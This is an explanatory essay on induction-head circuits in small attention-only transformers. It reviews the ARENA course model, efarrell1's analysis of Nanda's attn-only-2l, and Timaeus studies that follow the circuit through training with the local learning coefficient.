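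Scores from the course notebook come out slightly low, though this doesn't change the ranking of the heads. The notebook averages a whole diagonal of the attention pattern, which for a 50-token block includes two cells from the first copy as well as the 50 from the second. One of the two extra cells measures attention to the start token, where induction heads attend when nothing matches. A flawless induction head would therefore score about 51/52, or 0.98.

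The companion lesson recommends repeating the search with other random blocks and block lengths, and then shuffling the second half, which should weaken the pattern. It also warns that head 1.4 can look like an induction head on repeated tokens and like a first-token head on ordinary prose. The label "induction head" describes what 1.4 does when the current token has appeared earlier in the sequence.

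One previous-token head and two induction heads fit the original 2021 account.

### Attribution and ablation

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not whether its output helps the prediction. Direct logit attribution partly addresses this by splitting the correct token's logit into contributions from each part of the model. Here there are 25, one from the current token's embedding and one from each head. Apart from any constant biases, they add up exactly to the logit, because the model has no normalisation step to rescale the total.

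A head's logit attribution can still be misleading. If a head adds 3 to every token's logit, its attribution for the correct token is 3, but the probabilities don't change. Subtracting the head's average effect across all tokens removes this problem.

Attribution can also miss the previous-token head. Head 0.7 helps by changing where 1.4 and 1.10 attend, and its direct contribution to the correct logit could be close to zero. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, another explainer for the chapter, gives this as the reason for combining attribution with analysis of composition.

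Ablation does pick up the indirect effect. TransformerLens, the course's software library, lets students overwrite a head's output while the model is running, and the second-layer heads then compute their attention from the altered stream. Removing 0.7 in this full ablation should therefore damage the attention of both induction heads. An earlier version of the companion course, arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, recommends comparing the intact model's loss on the second copy with the loss without the candidate head and the loss without a head with a low induction score. The last loss matters because removing almost any head may do some harm.

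Setting a head's output to zero may also give later heads an input unlike any in training, so cohlem prefers to replace the output with its average over many examples. For a previous-token head, the average keeps the constant part of the output and removes the part that depends on the token, which induction needs.

### Adding two copying matrices

Students next work with the full OV matrix, the token-to-token matrix for copying. It has about 2.5 billion entries, but its low rank lets students store it as two thin matrices with about 6.4 million entries in total. The TransformerLens class *FactoredMatrix* computes eigenvalues and norms from these two matrices without forming their full product.

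Diagonal accuracy then takes one line of code, as in a script that the GitHub user Mihonarium posted in June 2023. A second function in the script counts a diagonal entry as correct if it is among the five largest, to allow for near-duplicates.

The exercise measures this accuracy for a single induction head and for both heads together. The comparison makes sense because head outputs add. Textbook descriptions usually join the heads' values end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix, but *Rethinking Value and Output Matrices in Multi-Head Attention* (2025) rewrites the calculation as a sum with one term per head. If 1.4 and 1.10 put attention weights a and b on position j, together they add

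`a W_OV(1.4) x_j + b W_OV(1.10) x_j`

to the residual stream. When a and b are equal, this becomes

`a (W_OV(1.4) + W_OV(1.10)) x_j`,

and the two heads act as one head whose OV matrix is the sum. The rank of that sum can reach 128, against 64 for either head alone. On repeated random tokens, two heads with induction scores near 1 must put nearly equal weight on the same position, so the sum is a good description there. On ordinary text the weights may differ.

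A single summed matrix would not describe heads that divide the work by copying from different places. In *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads learn opposite orders of preference over a few special tokens. If the context contains a 2 and a 3, one head attends to the 2 and the other to the 3.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Two heads can each copy half of a vocabulary well and still look like good copiers of all of it. Take the tokens "cat", "dog", "Cat" and "Dog", and let each head affect only the two spellings of the word it attends to:

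| Head attends to | First head: lower-case / capitalised logit | Second head: lower-case / capitalised logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" or "dog" | +4 / +2 | +1 / +2 | +5 / +4 |
| "Cat" or "Dog" | +2 / +1 | +2 / +4 | +4 / +5 |

When the first head attends to "Cat", it raises the logit for "Cat" by 1 but the logit for "cat" by 2. It gets both capitalised tokens wrong in this way, so its diagonal accuracy is 50%. The second head gets both lower-case tokens wrong, but the sum of the two heads gets all four tokens right.

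The copying score doesn't reveal the errors. For each word, the first head has the matrix `[[4,2],[2,1]]`, whose eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so its score over both words is 10/10 = 1. The second head and the sum also score 1.

A plot might not reveal that a token raises another token's logit more than its own. Every token raises its own logit, so all the diagonal entries are positive, and plots of real vocabularies usually show only a sample of tokens. Mihonarium's plots show 1,024, about 2% of the vocabulary. If each token raises one other token's logit more than its own, that other token is missing from the plot about 98% of the time. The diagonal can therefore look almost perfect even when accuracy over the whole vocabulary is poor.

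The sum assumes that both heads attend equally, but in this example the results for all four tokens are still correct as long as neither head's attention weight is more than twice the other's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, however, attending to "Cat" raises "cat" by 2.4 and "Cat" by only 2.1.

Ablating either of these heads improves some predictions and worsens others. Suppose the four tokens are the whole vocabulary, all other contributions are zero and both heads attend fully to "cat", which is the correct next token. Together, the heads give it a probability of 72%. Without the second head this rises to 85%, and without the first it falls to 22%. Averaged over the four tokens, removing either head raises the loss from 0.32 to 0.83. A student who looked only at the average would conclude that both heads help and miss that each makes half the predictions worse.

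### What a gap in accuracy would mean

Neither arena-in-12-weeks nor cohlem gives a diagonal accuracy, so their accounts support the roles of heads 1.4 and 1.10 but do not show how precisely either head copies. Even a large gap in accuracy between one head and the pair would not prove that the heads divide the vocabulary between them, because two heads that make independent errors would also produce such a gap.

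Suppose each head raises every token's own logit by 4 on average, and each entry in its matrix also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A token counts as correct if its diagonal entry exceeds 50,277 others, the largest of which is typically about 4.2. One head is correct for about 41% of tokens. Adding two such heads together doubles the signal to 8 but raises the error's standard deviation only to 1.4, so accuracy rises to about 91% even though neither head specialises in anything.

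The two explanations differ in how much the heads' errors overlap. In the four-token example, the heads never fail on the same token. In the example with random errors, each head fails on 59% of tokens, so both fail on about 35% of the vocabulary by chance. Listing the errors of 1.4 and 1.10 side by side would show which explanation is closer to the truth, and would take only a few more lines of code.

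The gap could also come from the limited rank of a single head, but 64 dimensions might be enough. If the embeddings pointed in random directions and the unembedding used the same vectors, a head that kept 64 of the 768 dimensions would raise each token's own logit by about eight standard deviations, compared with about four for the strongest competing token. That assumption is optimistic, since real embedding and unembedding matrices differ and vocabularies contain many near-duplicates.

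Mihonarium's script uses a model's actual embeddings to test whether an OV circuit's rank limits how well it can copy tokens. The script doesn't name the model, but its dimensions and its use of heads 1.4 and 1.10 match attn_only_2L_half. The script trains a new rank-64 OV circuit for 120,000 steps purely to copy tokens, then compares its rank with that of the sum of the two learned circuits. If the new circuit copied almost every token, rank could not explain why a learned head does worse.

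Mihonarium posted the code without results, and a poor result would be hard to interpret. Each training step only tests whether the circuit picks the right token from a random batch of 1,024, while the accuracy test uses the whole vocabulary. Over the full run, a given token shares a batch with its closest near-duplicate only about 50 times. The circuit might therefore fail to distinguish the two because of too little training, even if 64 dimensions were enough to separate them.

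In 2024, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* examined why a model needs several induction heads and how those heads depend on each other. The question isn't limited to this teaching model, since copying is also imperfect in models that researchers trained from several seeds.

### Matching by position and by token

For head 0.7, students examine a matrix of positions instead of tokens. If e is a token's embedding and p the embedding of its position, then up to a constant scale the head's score is

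`(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j)`.

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only `p_i^T W_QK p_j` depends on the positions alone. Collecting that term for every pair of positions gives a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. If we mask future positions and apply softmax to each row, the matrix for a previous-token head should have nearly all its weight one place left of the diagonal.

This test checks where the head tends to attend from every position, without requiring a choice of text. The other three terms could still make the head attend elsewhere for particular words, so the test doesn't rule out token influence. The attention patterns on real text provide a check for that.

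The K-composition matrix then tests whether the induction heads match identical tokens using what 0.7 has written. Here students compute diagonal accuracy by rows.

Adding the matrices of 1.4 and 1.10 would be a mistake here, because each head applies softmax to its own scores before the heads' outputs are added, so the model never uses the summed scores. If 1.4 could match only lower-case tokens and 1.10 only capitalised ones, the summed matrix might have a perfect diagonal even though, for every token, one of the two heads attended to the wrong place. The weights a and b would then differ greatly, and the argument for adding the OV matrices would also fail.

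A moderate accuracy is also less worrying for matching than for copying, because in attention the correct token competes only with the other tokens in the context, not with the whole vocabulary as in next-token prediction. In the earlier example, with an average signal of 4 and random errors of 1, the correct entry scores highest for 41% of tokens against the whole vocabulary, but for about 94% against 49 random others. Natural text would be somewhat harder, because related words tend to appear together.

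At the end of the exercise, students compare the model's composition scores with those of random matrices. If the account is right, the key-composition scores linking head 0.7 to heads 1.4 and 1.10 should be well above the random baseline.

Students in the course pick their heads from attention patterns before they look at any weights. Elhage and colleagues worked in the opposite order, which exposed them to the charge of circularity. For the students, a high composition score at the end is therefore separate evidence, as long as the code multiplies the matrices in the right order. The TransformerLens class offers both the product of its two factors and the reverse product, so a student could still repeat the mistake behind the faulty 2021 diagram.

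### What a public exercise can establish

The model is public and small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so errors in analyses of it are easy to find. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide for newcomers, recommends Callum McDougall's tutorials on TransformerLens and induction heads, so people regularly work through this kind of analysis. If head 0.7 did not attend to the previous token, someone would very likely have noticed.

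A thousand reruns on the same weights are evidence about only one training run. They can reveal mistakes in the analysis, but they can't show whether the model is unusual. Suppose only one training run in ten produced a clean circuit. A teacher who looked through twenty models would have an 88% chance of finding at least one with a clean circuit, and every student given that model would then confirm the circuit. There is no sign that anyone chose this model that way, but the students' results would look the same if someone had. The companion lesson explains the choice by the model's simplicity, since its attention circuits are "unusually exposed" without layers of neurons or normalisation.

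The course also tells students what an induction head does, which measurements to make and in what order, and published solutions are available. Agreement between two students' notes is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two researchers who did not know the answer in advance. The exercise concentrates on three of the 24 heads, so it provides little evidence for the 2021 claim that the remaining heads work alone.

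A learner adds more by applying the method to another model. The 2023 post *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* does this, after its author had worked for about eight hours, mostly on the ARENA material.

New code run on the old weights can also contain errors. The script *induction_experiment.py* uses attn_only_2L_half to test an automatic method that removes heads one at a time when they seem not to matter for induction. According to its comments, the script judges importance by the average logit of the target token in the repeated half, but the code averages the logit of the current token at each position over both halves. Induction should raise the logit of the next token, so the method could remove head 1.4 or 1.10 and measure little change.

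## The TransformerLens two-layer model and its second backward-looking head

In the ARENA model, two induction heads use the output of one previous-token head, much as the 2021 account describes. Another public model, attn-only-2l, has a previous-token head and a second first-layer head that reads from further back, and its induction head appears to use both. The model comes with TransformerLens, the software library that ARENA students use.

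Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper and the creator of TransformerLens, trained attn-only-2l as one of 12 small language models for others to study. According to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the models have one to four layers, and each was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Nanda put the weights on Hugging Face as *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*. The file of starting weights, *model_init.pth*, is 210 MB, enough for about 52 million parameters at four bytes each.

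| | 2021 and ARENA models | attn-only-2l |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | 12 | 8 |
| Residual stream | 768 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Position information | Only in queries and keys | Learned embeddings in the residual stream |

The last row matters most for a replication because, with positions in the residual stream, a model can continue repeated text by copying positions instead of tokens. Nanda calls this pointer arithmetic. A first-layer head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position, then a second-layer head adds one to that position and attends there. Nanda writes that models with learned position embeddings form induction heads less easily, and guesses that having two methods available weakens the training signal for each. The ARENA model's design favours the token-matching circuit, so attn-only-2l is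 the harder test.

The model is a new training run on different data, but Nanda, who made it, already knew the circuit well. He had worked on transformer circuits at Anthropic with Chris Olah, and was doing independent research by the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023). Someone else, the GitHub user efarrell1, analyzed the model in a series of undated blog posts, which cite Olsson and colleagues and so date from 2022 or later.

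### A map of induction scores

Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows how common high induction scores are. It maps the score of every head in about 40 open models, including his own small ones, and displays each model as a grid with one cell per head.

Nanda cites this map to support the claim that induction heads occur in every multi-layer model anyone had examined, up to at least 13 billion parameters. The map is much better evidence than any single model that the attention pattern is common, but it contains only attention patterns. Nanda also describes anti-induction heads, which attend to the same token as induction heads but lower its logit, and the two would look the same on the map. The map also cannot show whether a high-scoring head gets its information from a previous-token head or by pointer arithmetic.

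Nanda gave all his models of the same depth the same starting weights and data order, so that he could compare their types of neurons. If attn-only-2l and his other two-layer models agree, that would be weak evidence of what a different seed would produce.

### Two heads that look back

The induction head in attn-only-2l is L1H6. (In the notation used for the ARENA model it would be 1.6, but here the letters help to keep heads apart from attention weights.) The previous-token head is L0H3. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, efarrell1 separated the effect of position on this head from the effect of the tokens by running the model with only its position embeddings, then with only its token embeddings, then with both. The results describe attention from position 8, averaged over random tokens:

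| Input | Attention scores | Attention after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | Highest one back, then the current position and two back, about equal | All one back |
| Tokens only | Flat, except for a high score on the start token | All on the start token |
| Both | Same peak, but lower | Mostly split between one back and the start token, with about 0.07 each on the current token and two back |

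The position-only run shows that L0H3 can find the previous token using position alone. The token-only run shows little about whether the head prefers some tokens to others, because averaging over random tokens gives every position after the start token about the same score even when that preference is strong.

Adding a constant to every score would not change the attention pattern, so the lower peak in the combined run needs another explanation. Layer normalisation may be the cause, if the model uses it before its heads. Adding a token embedding makes each vector longer, and rescaling the vector then shrinks the part that encodes position.

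The other backward-looking head is L0H0, which efarrell1 calls the look-back-two head. With position embeddings alone, it puts about 0.59 of its attention two tokens back, 0.28 one back and 0.10 three back. Adding token embeddings spreads its attention further, to the current token and those four and five back, so the head writes something like a weighted average of recent tokens. This head resembles the extra one in the corrected 2021 diagram.

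In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, efarrell1 plotted the learned position embeddings along their main directions of variation and found that they form a helix, as Adam Yedidia had already found in GPT-2. On a helix, a step of one position is nearly the same rotation wherever it starts, so a head can use a single QK circuit to attend one or two positions back from anywhere in the context.

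To see this with one pair of dimensions, give position n the coordinates (cos ωn, sin ωn). If the QK circuit rotates by the angle ω, then the score from position i to position j is

`cos(ω(i − j − 1))`,

which is highest when j is one less than i. The current position and the one two back both score cos ω. This symmetry matches the nearly equal scores that efarrell1 measured for L0H3.

The rotation can correspond to a fractional number of positions. L0H0 gives a weight of 0.28 to the token one position back and 0.10 to the token three back, so their scores differ by about 1. A parabola through the head's three largest scores peaks about 1.8 positions back. The name "look-back-two" is therefore slightly too precise, and the head's blurred window may result from a rotation of that size.

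Positions 0 and 1023 are exceptions to the pattern. The embedding of position 1023, the last one, lies near the centre of the plot instead of on the helix. If the training texts were 1,024 tokens long, that position had no next token to predict and no later position could attend to it, so its embedding received no gradient from the prediction loss. Position 0 always held the start token in training, and this visibly affects the circuit.

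### Choosing between two earlier matches

Suppose a text contains "John Smith said" and later "Mary Smith left", and the model then reads "John Smith" again. If it matches only on "Smith", "said" and "left" are equally good candidates for the next word. It has to use "John" as well to choose "said".

Nanda calls matching on one token "strict induction". He expects models to learn more general forms too, because a single repeated token is often not part of a longer repetition, and a longer match is a better cue. In *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, efarrell1 gives two reasons why even a two-layer model might use capacity to match longer sequences. Words often consist of more than two tokens, and text repeats itself, especially in programming languages. The second reason is somewhat persuasive for this model because one-fifth of its training data was Python.

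The experiment used random tokens in place of names. Each sequence contained A, some shared tokens and B, then C, the same shared tokens and D, and finally A and the shared tokens again. The correct next token is B, but D also follows the shared tokens earlier in the sequence, so only the A before them distinguishes B from D. efarrell1 varied the number of shared tokens from zero to four and averaged over 1,000 random sequences. "Length" counts everything from A to B.

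| Length | From the final token back to A | From B back to A | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit difference, B minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

(The post illustrates length 5 with four shared tokens, which by its own count is length 6. The distances above follow the count.)

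The row for length 2 shows ordinary induction. With no shared tokens, D doesn't follow a copy of the current token, so it isn't a real alternative to B. It becomes one at length 3, where the model gives B an average probability five times that of D. The preference for B then weakens with each extra token and disappears at length 6.

The two probabilities sum to 0.065 at length 2, 0.078 at length 3 and about 0.096 at lengths 5 and 6. So a longer shared stretch makes the model predict a repeated passage more strongly, but makes it worse at identifying which passage is being repeated.

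All these probabilities are low in absolute terms, though a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens would give B only 0.00002. Random tokens are unlike the training data, and nothing else indicates that repetition is likely. The figures are more useful for comparing rows than for judging how well the model would predict real text.

efarrell1 counts length 5 as a success because B is ahead on average. The table gives no spread, so it is hard to say how often B wins on individual sequences. If the logit difference varied between sequences with a standard deviation of 3, its average over 1,000 of them would be uncertain by about 0.2 either way. In that case, 0.32 would be a real preference for B and −0.14 would be compatible with none.

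The order of the two passages slightly disadvantages B, because L1H6 attends slightly more to later positions and D comes after B. When efarrell1 put the passage containing B second at length 3, B's probability rose slightly. The results for lengths 3 to 5 are therefore, if anything, underestimates.

### What the query has to contain

The minimal circuit cannot solve the "Smith" problem, because its query contains only the current token. The query also needs the first name, which takes Q-composition with a first-layer head. The keys need it too, since the previous-token head writes "Smith" at both candidates. With L0H0's position-only weights, the residual stream would hold the following:

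| Position | Token there | Mainly from L0H3 | Mainly from L0H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "said" | said | Smith | John (0.59), Smith (0.28) |
| "left" | left | Smith | Mary (0.59), Smith (0.28) |
| Final "Smith" | Smith | John | the token before John (0.59), John (0.28) |

The induction head attends to both candidates because the final "Smith" matches what L0H3 wrote at each of them. It then favours "said" because "John" in the query matches the "John" that L0H0 wrote into the key. efarrell1 proposes essentially this mechanism, in which L1H6 uses the output of the two backward-looking heads in both its query and its keys.

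The proposal implies that the ability should fade once A is too far back for L0H0 to attend to it, and the table is consistent with this. At length 4, B's key must draw on the token three positions back, where the head's position-only weight is 0.10. At length 5, it must draw on the token four positions back, which the head reaches only because token embeddings spread out its attention. efarrell1 expects larger models, with heads that reach further, to handle longer sequences.

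At length 3, A is one position before the final token, so the previous-token head, L0H3, can supply it to the query. At lengths 4 and 5, A is two or three positions back, so L0H0 has to supply it.

efarrell1 tested this by activation patching, which means copying a component's activations from one run of a model into another. The corrupted prompt was the same as the original except that C replaced A in the last stretch, which makes D the correct answer. A head scores near 1 if copying its activations restores the original preference for B, and near 0 if it has no effect. L1H6 mattered a great deal at every length. At length 3, both L0H3 and L0H0 were important. At lengths 4 and 5, L0H0 was the most important first-layer head and L0H3 mattered less.

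This is good evidence for Q-composition, but the test measures only which heads carry A to the query. The two prompts are identical until the last stretch, so the keys at B and D are the same in both runs, and patching a first-layer head cannot change them. A low score for L0H3 at length 5 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit has stopped using it. On efarrell1's account, L0H3 still writes the key that makes the induction head attend to B and D.

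The claim that L0H0 supplies the keys rests on its attention pattern and on the way performance fades with length. Replacing the first A in the prompt instead of the last one would test it directly. One could also check the weights, by multiplying out

`W_E^T W_OV(L0H3)^T W_QK(L1H6) W_OV(L0H0) W_E`.

This is a matching matrix with a first-layer head on each side. Its rows are the tokens that reach the query through L0H3, and its columns are the tokens that reach the key through L0H0. A clean diagonal would show that the induction head matches identical tokens even when they arrive through different heads. The post does not include this calculation, so the evidence for the longer circuit is behavioural, whereas the 2021 paper checked the simpler circuit in the weights.

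Still, the result suggests what induction heads use such a head for, which the corrected 2021 diagram left open. In attn-only-2l, the head helps to choose between candidates that a one-token match would leave tied. efarrell1 measured this effect on constructed sequences and not on the model's loss, so there is no figure to compare with Redwood's 10% gain from two-token matches, which Olsson and colleagues published.

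In larger models, separate heads may handle short and long matches. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers read through the ten features most strongly associated with each head. Head 5.1's features responded mainly when at least two tokens matched, while head 5.5 mostly did short-prefix induction. With only eight heads in a layer, attn-only-2l seems to handle both short and long matches with one head.

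### Does the window record order?

A weighted average of recent tokens is a poor record of their order. efarrell1 suspected that L0H0's output might not encode order at all, which would cause a kind of induction bug, and tried to provoke one. With the tokens renamed for readability, the prompt was

`A P Q B  C Q P D  A P Q B  C Q P D  P A Q`.

Before the final Q, Q has appeared four times, twice in "P Q B" and twice in "C Q P". The last two tokens, A Q, never occur together earlier, so a head that matched exact pairs would not favor either B or P. But the model's logit for B was 5.61 higher than its logit for P. A and P both appear shortly before B and shortly before the final Q, but in a different order, so efarrell1 tentatively concluded that the head isn't very sensitive to order.

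The position-only weights suggest why the preference could be so strong. L0H0 attends most to the token two back, and P is two back from both the final Q and B. If tokens match only themselves and the strength of a match is the product of the weights in the two windows, P contributes 0.59 × 0.59 and A contributes 0.28 × 0.10, for a total of about 0.38. The correct order, A P Q, would give 0.28 × 0.59 + 0.59 × 0.10, or about 0.22, so along this route alone the scrambled ending would match better.

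This happens because the same head, L0H0, supplies both windows. An exact match requires comparing the token one back from the current position with the token two back from the candidate, and so on. L0H0 applies the same weights at both places, so its windows are misaligned by one token. The previous-token head partly corrects this. It would put P in the query for the correct ending, where P matches L0H0's strongest entry at B.

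So the model may well record more about order than this test suggests. The test lacks a comparison with the same prompt ending in A P Q. If that ending gave a logit difference close to 5.61, order would hardly matter, but a much larger difference would show that the model uses order.

An order-sensitive circuit of the same size is possible in principle. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with two heads in the first layer and one in the second can match contexts of any fixed length k. The best earlier constructions needed three layers. One of the first-layer heads spreads its attention over the last k tokens in proportion to powers of three:

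`weight on the token i places back = 3^i / (1 + 3 + … + 3^(k−1))`.

For k = 3, the weights are 1/13 on the current token, 3/13 on the token one back and 9/13 on the token two back. Swapping two different tokens changes the weighted sum, so the sum preserves information about their order. The version without MLP layers relies on layer normalisation of the second-layer head's queries and keys to compare contexts.

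L0H0's weights are also unequal, so its output must contain some information about order. But the proof shows only what suitable weights could do, not that training produces them. In attn-only-2l, training seems to have produced a rougher version that works for two or three extra tokens.

### The preference for recent matches

*'Recency bias' in an induction head* examines what happens when A has appeared twice, followed once by B and once by C, and there is no match longer than A itself to favor either one. efarrell1 placed A B near the start of a 13-token sequence, ended the sequence with A, and moved A C through the positions in between, averaging each arrangement over 2,000 random samples.

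When A C was far from the end, B and C were about equally likely. Once the second A came within four tokens of the final one, the probability of C rose significantly, while B's stayed about the same. L1H6 also attended somewhat more to C. On sequences of random tokens without repetition, it tended to attend more to more recent positions, and a noisier version of this trend extended over 48 tokens.

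efarrell1 still found the trend after removing the position embeddings, which counts against the obvious explanation that the head uses position information. The trend also remained when efarrell1 ablated almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads. efarrell1 attributes it to most first-layer heads spreading their attention over many tokens, because an average of many unrelated vectors is short. The average of n unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two and 0.14 for 50. First-layer outputs therefore shrink as the text goes on, and a later head can detect this without any explicit record of position. The exception is L0H7, whose output shrinks much less because it attends mostly to the current token.

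This explains why the head might treat positions differently, but not why it favours later ones. It would favour them only if the first-layer outputs lowered L1H6's scores on average, so that positions with less of this output received more attention. The change should also be gradual under this explanation, but the probability of C rose mainly within the last four tokens.

The look-back-two head could account for that part. When a candidate is close to the current position, L0H0's two windows contain some of the same tokens, and this overlap may affect L1H6 as a longer match would. By the product rule used above, the overlap is 0 when the candidate is three positions back, 0.03 when it is two back and 0.22 when it is one back. L0H0's window is wider on real inputs, which would extend the overlap by a few positions. Repeating the 13-token test with L0H0 ablated would test this explanation.

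Whatever the cause, the bias is consistent with the definition of an induction head. Nanda notes that these heads typically spread their attention over the tokens that followed each earlier copy of the current token, but that a head attending only to the token after the most recent copy would also count.

### When the repeated token comes first

The circuit fails completely when the first A is at position 0. When A B appeared at positions 1 and 2, after the start token, and A came up again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When efarrell1 left out the start token, the probability was 0.0000072, which is about 7,600 times lower and below a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens. L1H6's attention changed accordingly.

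In the position-only runs, L0H3 attends one position back from every position except position 1, where it fails to attend to position 0. This is a possible cause, because if L0H3 never copies A to position 1, B's key contains nothing for the later A to match. But L0H3's attention looked normal when token embeddings were included, so efarrell1 thinks the fault may lie in what L0H3 writes or in the queries and keys of L1H6.

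Moving A to position 0 also removes the start token, so the comparison changes two things. Nanda warns that his models always had a start token in training and "will likely break" without one. A prompt with a random token at position 0, followed by A B, would separate the two explanations. If induction worked there, the problem would be specific to copying from position 0. If it failed, the model would need the start token for induction anywhere in the text, perhaps because L1H6 has no other token to attend to when nothing matches.

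A test that omitted the start token and began with the pair to be repeated would show no induction in attn-only-2l, although the circuit works when the same pair follows a start token.

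## Small language models followed through training

The ARENA model and attn-only-2l each come from a single training run. Studying how the circuit forms, and how regularly, requires several runs and copies of the model saved during training. Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops in neural networks, has done such runs with a two-layer attention-only model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first of these in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, originally titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

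The model has about 3.4 million parameters, eight 32-dimensional heads in each layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a context length of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's, so many ordinary words are split into several tokens.

The researchers, vocabulary and seeds differ from those of the 2021 work, but the position encoding does not. Like the 2021 and ARENA models, this one uses position information only in queries and keys, which favours the token-matching circuit. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five seeds, and three later Timaeus papers use four seeds, the original run and three others. All four papers concentrate on the original run, so they are closer to four analyses of one model than to four replications.

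### The order of formation

In the original run, behaviours appeared in this order:

| Training steps | What appears | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone | The bigram score reaches its minimum |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | The n-gram score improves sharply |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
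| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads score higher on prefix matching |
| 17,000–50,000 | No further large change that the researchers could identify | – |

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. The bigram score compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows the current one in the training data, and a lower score means a closer match. Around step 900, the score came within 0.3 of the lowest possible value. In a one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison, the score reached its minimum at the same step.

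The n-gram score is the model's loss at the nth position of ordinary text divided by its loss on the last token of common n-token sequences, so losses of 6 and 3 would give a score of 2. The sequences, 1,000 of each length, came from splitting entries in GPT-2's full vocabulary into tokens from the smaller one. They are therefore largely words and pieces of words. One of the paper's examples of improvement is "Linux", which the model's tokenizer splits into "L", "in" and "ux". Position information became useful at the same point, step 900. Deleting the position embeddings made almost no difference to the loss before then, but made predictions worse afterwards.

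The last two scores use random tokens. For previous-token heads, Hoogland and colleagues measured attention from the last token of a sequence to the one before it. For induction heads, they placed A B in the first half of a sequence and A again in the second. As the induction heads formed, the model also became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th. It improved at completing later occurrences of "Dursley" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph from the 2021 paper.

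The paper defines its induction measurement as attention from the second A to the first A, which is probably a slip. An induction head attends to B, so it would score near zero on that measure. Later work on the same two heads confirmed that they attend to B.

The heads that later formed the circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention patterns changed much. They had therefore begun to use the same directions in the residual stream, but they may not yet have been matching tokens. The order also doesn't prove that the induction heads depended on the previous-token heads to form. Testing that requires intervening during training, as other researchers have done in models trained on images and labels.

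During training, this single model went through steps similar to those Olsson and colleagues found across models of different depth, where models without attention layers learn bigrams and one-layer models learn skip-trigrams.

### How precisely a head is set

Hoogland and colleagues chose the boundaries between stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep its loss low, rather than by looking at heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to one head at a time in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*.

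Consider all the settings of the weights, close to the trained ones, that raise the loss by less than some small amount t. They fill a certain volume. If we halve t, fewer settings qualify and the volume shrinks. The coefficient is the number of times the volume halves when t halves once, in the limit of very small t:

`λ = −log2( volume(t/2) / volume(t) )`.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below t run from −√t to √t. Halving t divides this range by √2, so the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A higher coefficient therefore means that more of the head's weights must be set precisely to keep the loss low.

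The refined coefficient holds the rest of the model fixed and varies only the head's own weights, about 33,000 of them here. Nobody can measure a volume in that many dimensions directly, so Wang and colleagues let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. The estimate is

`30 × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)`.

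If wandering raised the loss by 0.5 on average, the estimate would be 15. Researchers can also compute the loss on another kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much a head's weights matter for that text.

The theory assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true partway through a run. Nobody knows the true values for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the estimated values.

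### Sorting the heads

Wang and colleagues used clustering algorithms to group heads whose coefficients changed similarly during training, without giving the algorithms any information about where the heads attend.

In the second layer, the algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the other six. Two heads picked at random from the eight would have a 1 in 28 chance of being that pair. The first-layer heads separated less cleanly. When the algorithms made two groups, they put the two previous-token heads with head 0.5, which attends almost entirely to the current token, and head 0.0, which has a different role. With three groups, either 0.5 or 0.0 split off, depending on the algorithm.

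The sorting used no labels, but it was not blind, because the researchers chose the number of groups by eye and earlier work had already identified the previous-token and induction heads. Standard measures of clustering quality were little help with only eight curves per layer.

The other three runs provide a better test, because Wang and colleagues reused the groups they had fitted to the first run. Most heads landed in the right group. In one run, a previous-token head was grouped as a current-token head, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. The researchers favoured one algorithm partly because it transferred better to the new seeds, so this test was not completely independent of the results.

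The four runs contained these heads:

| Run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1, 1.3 | 11 |

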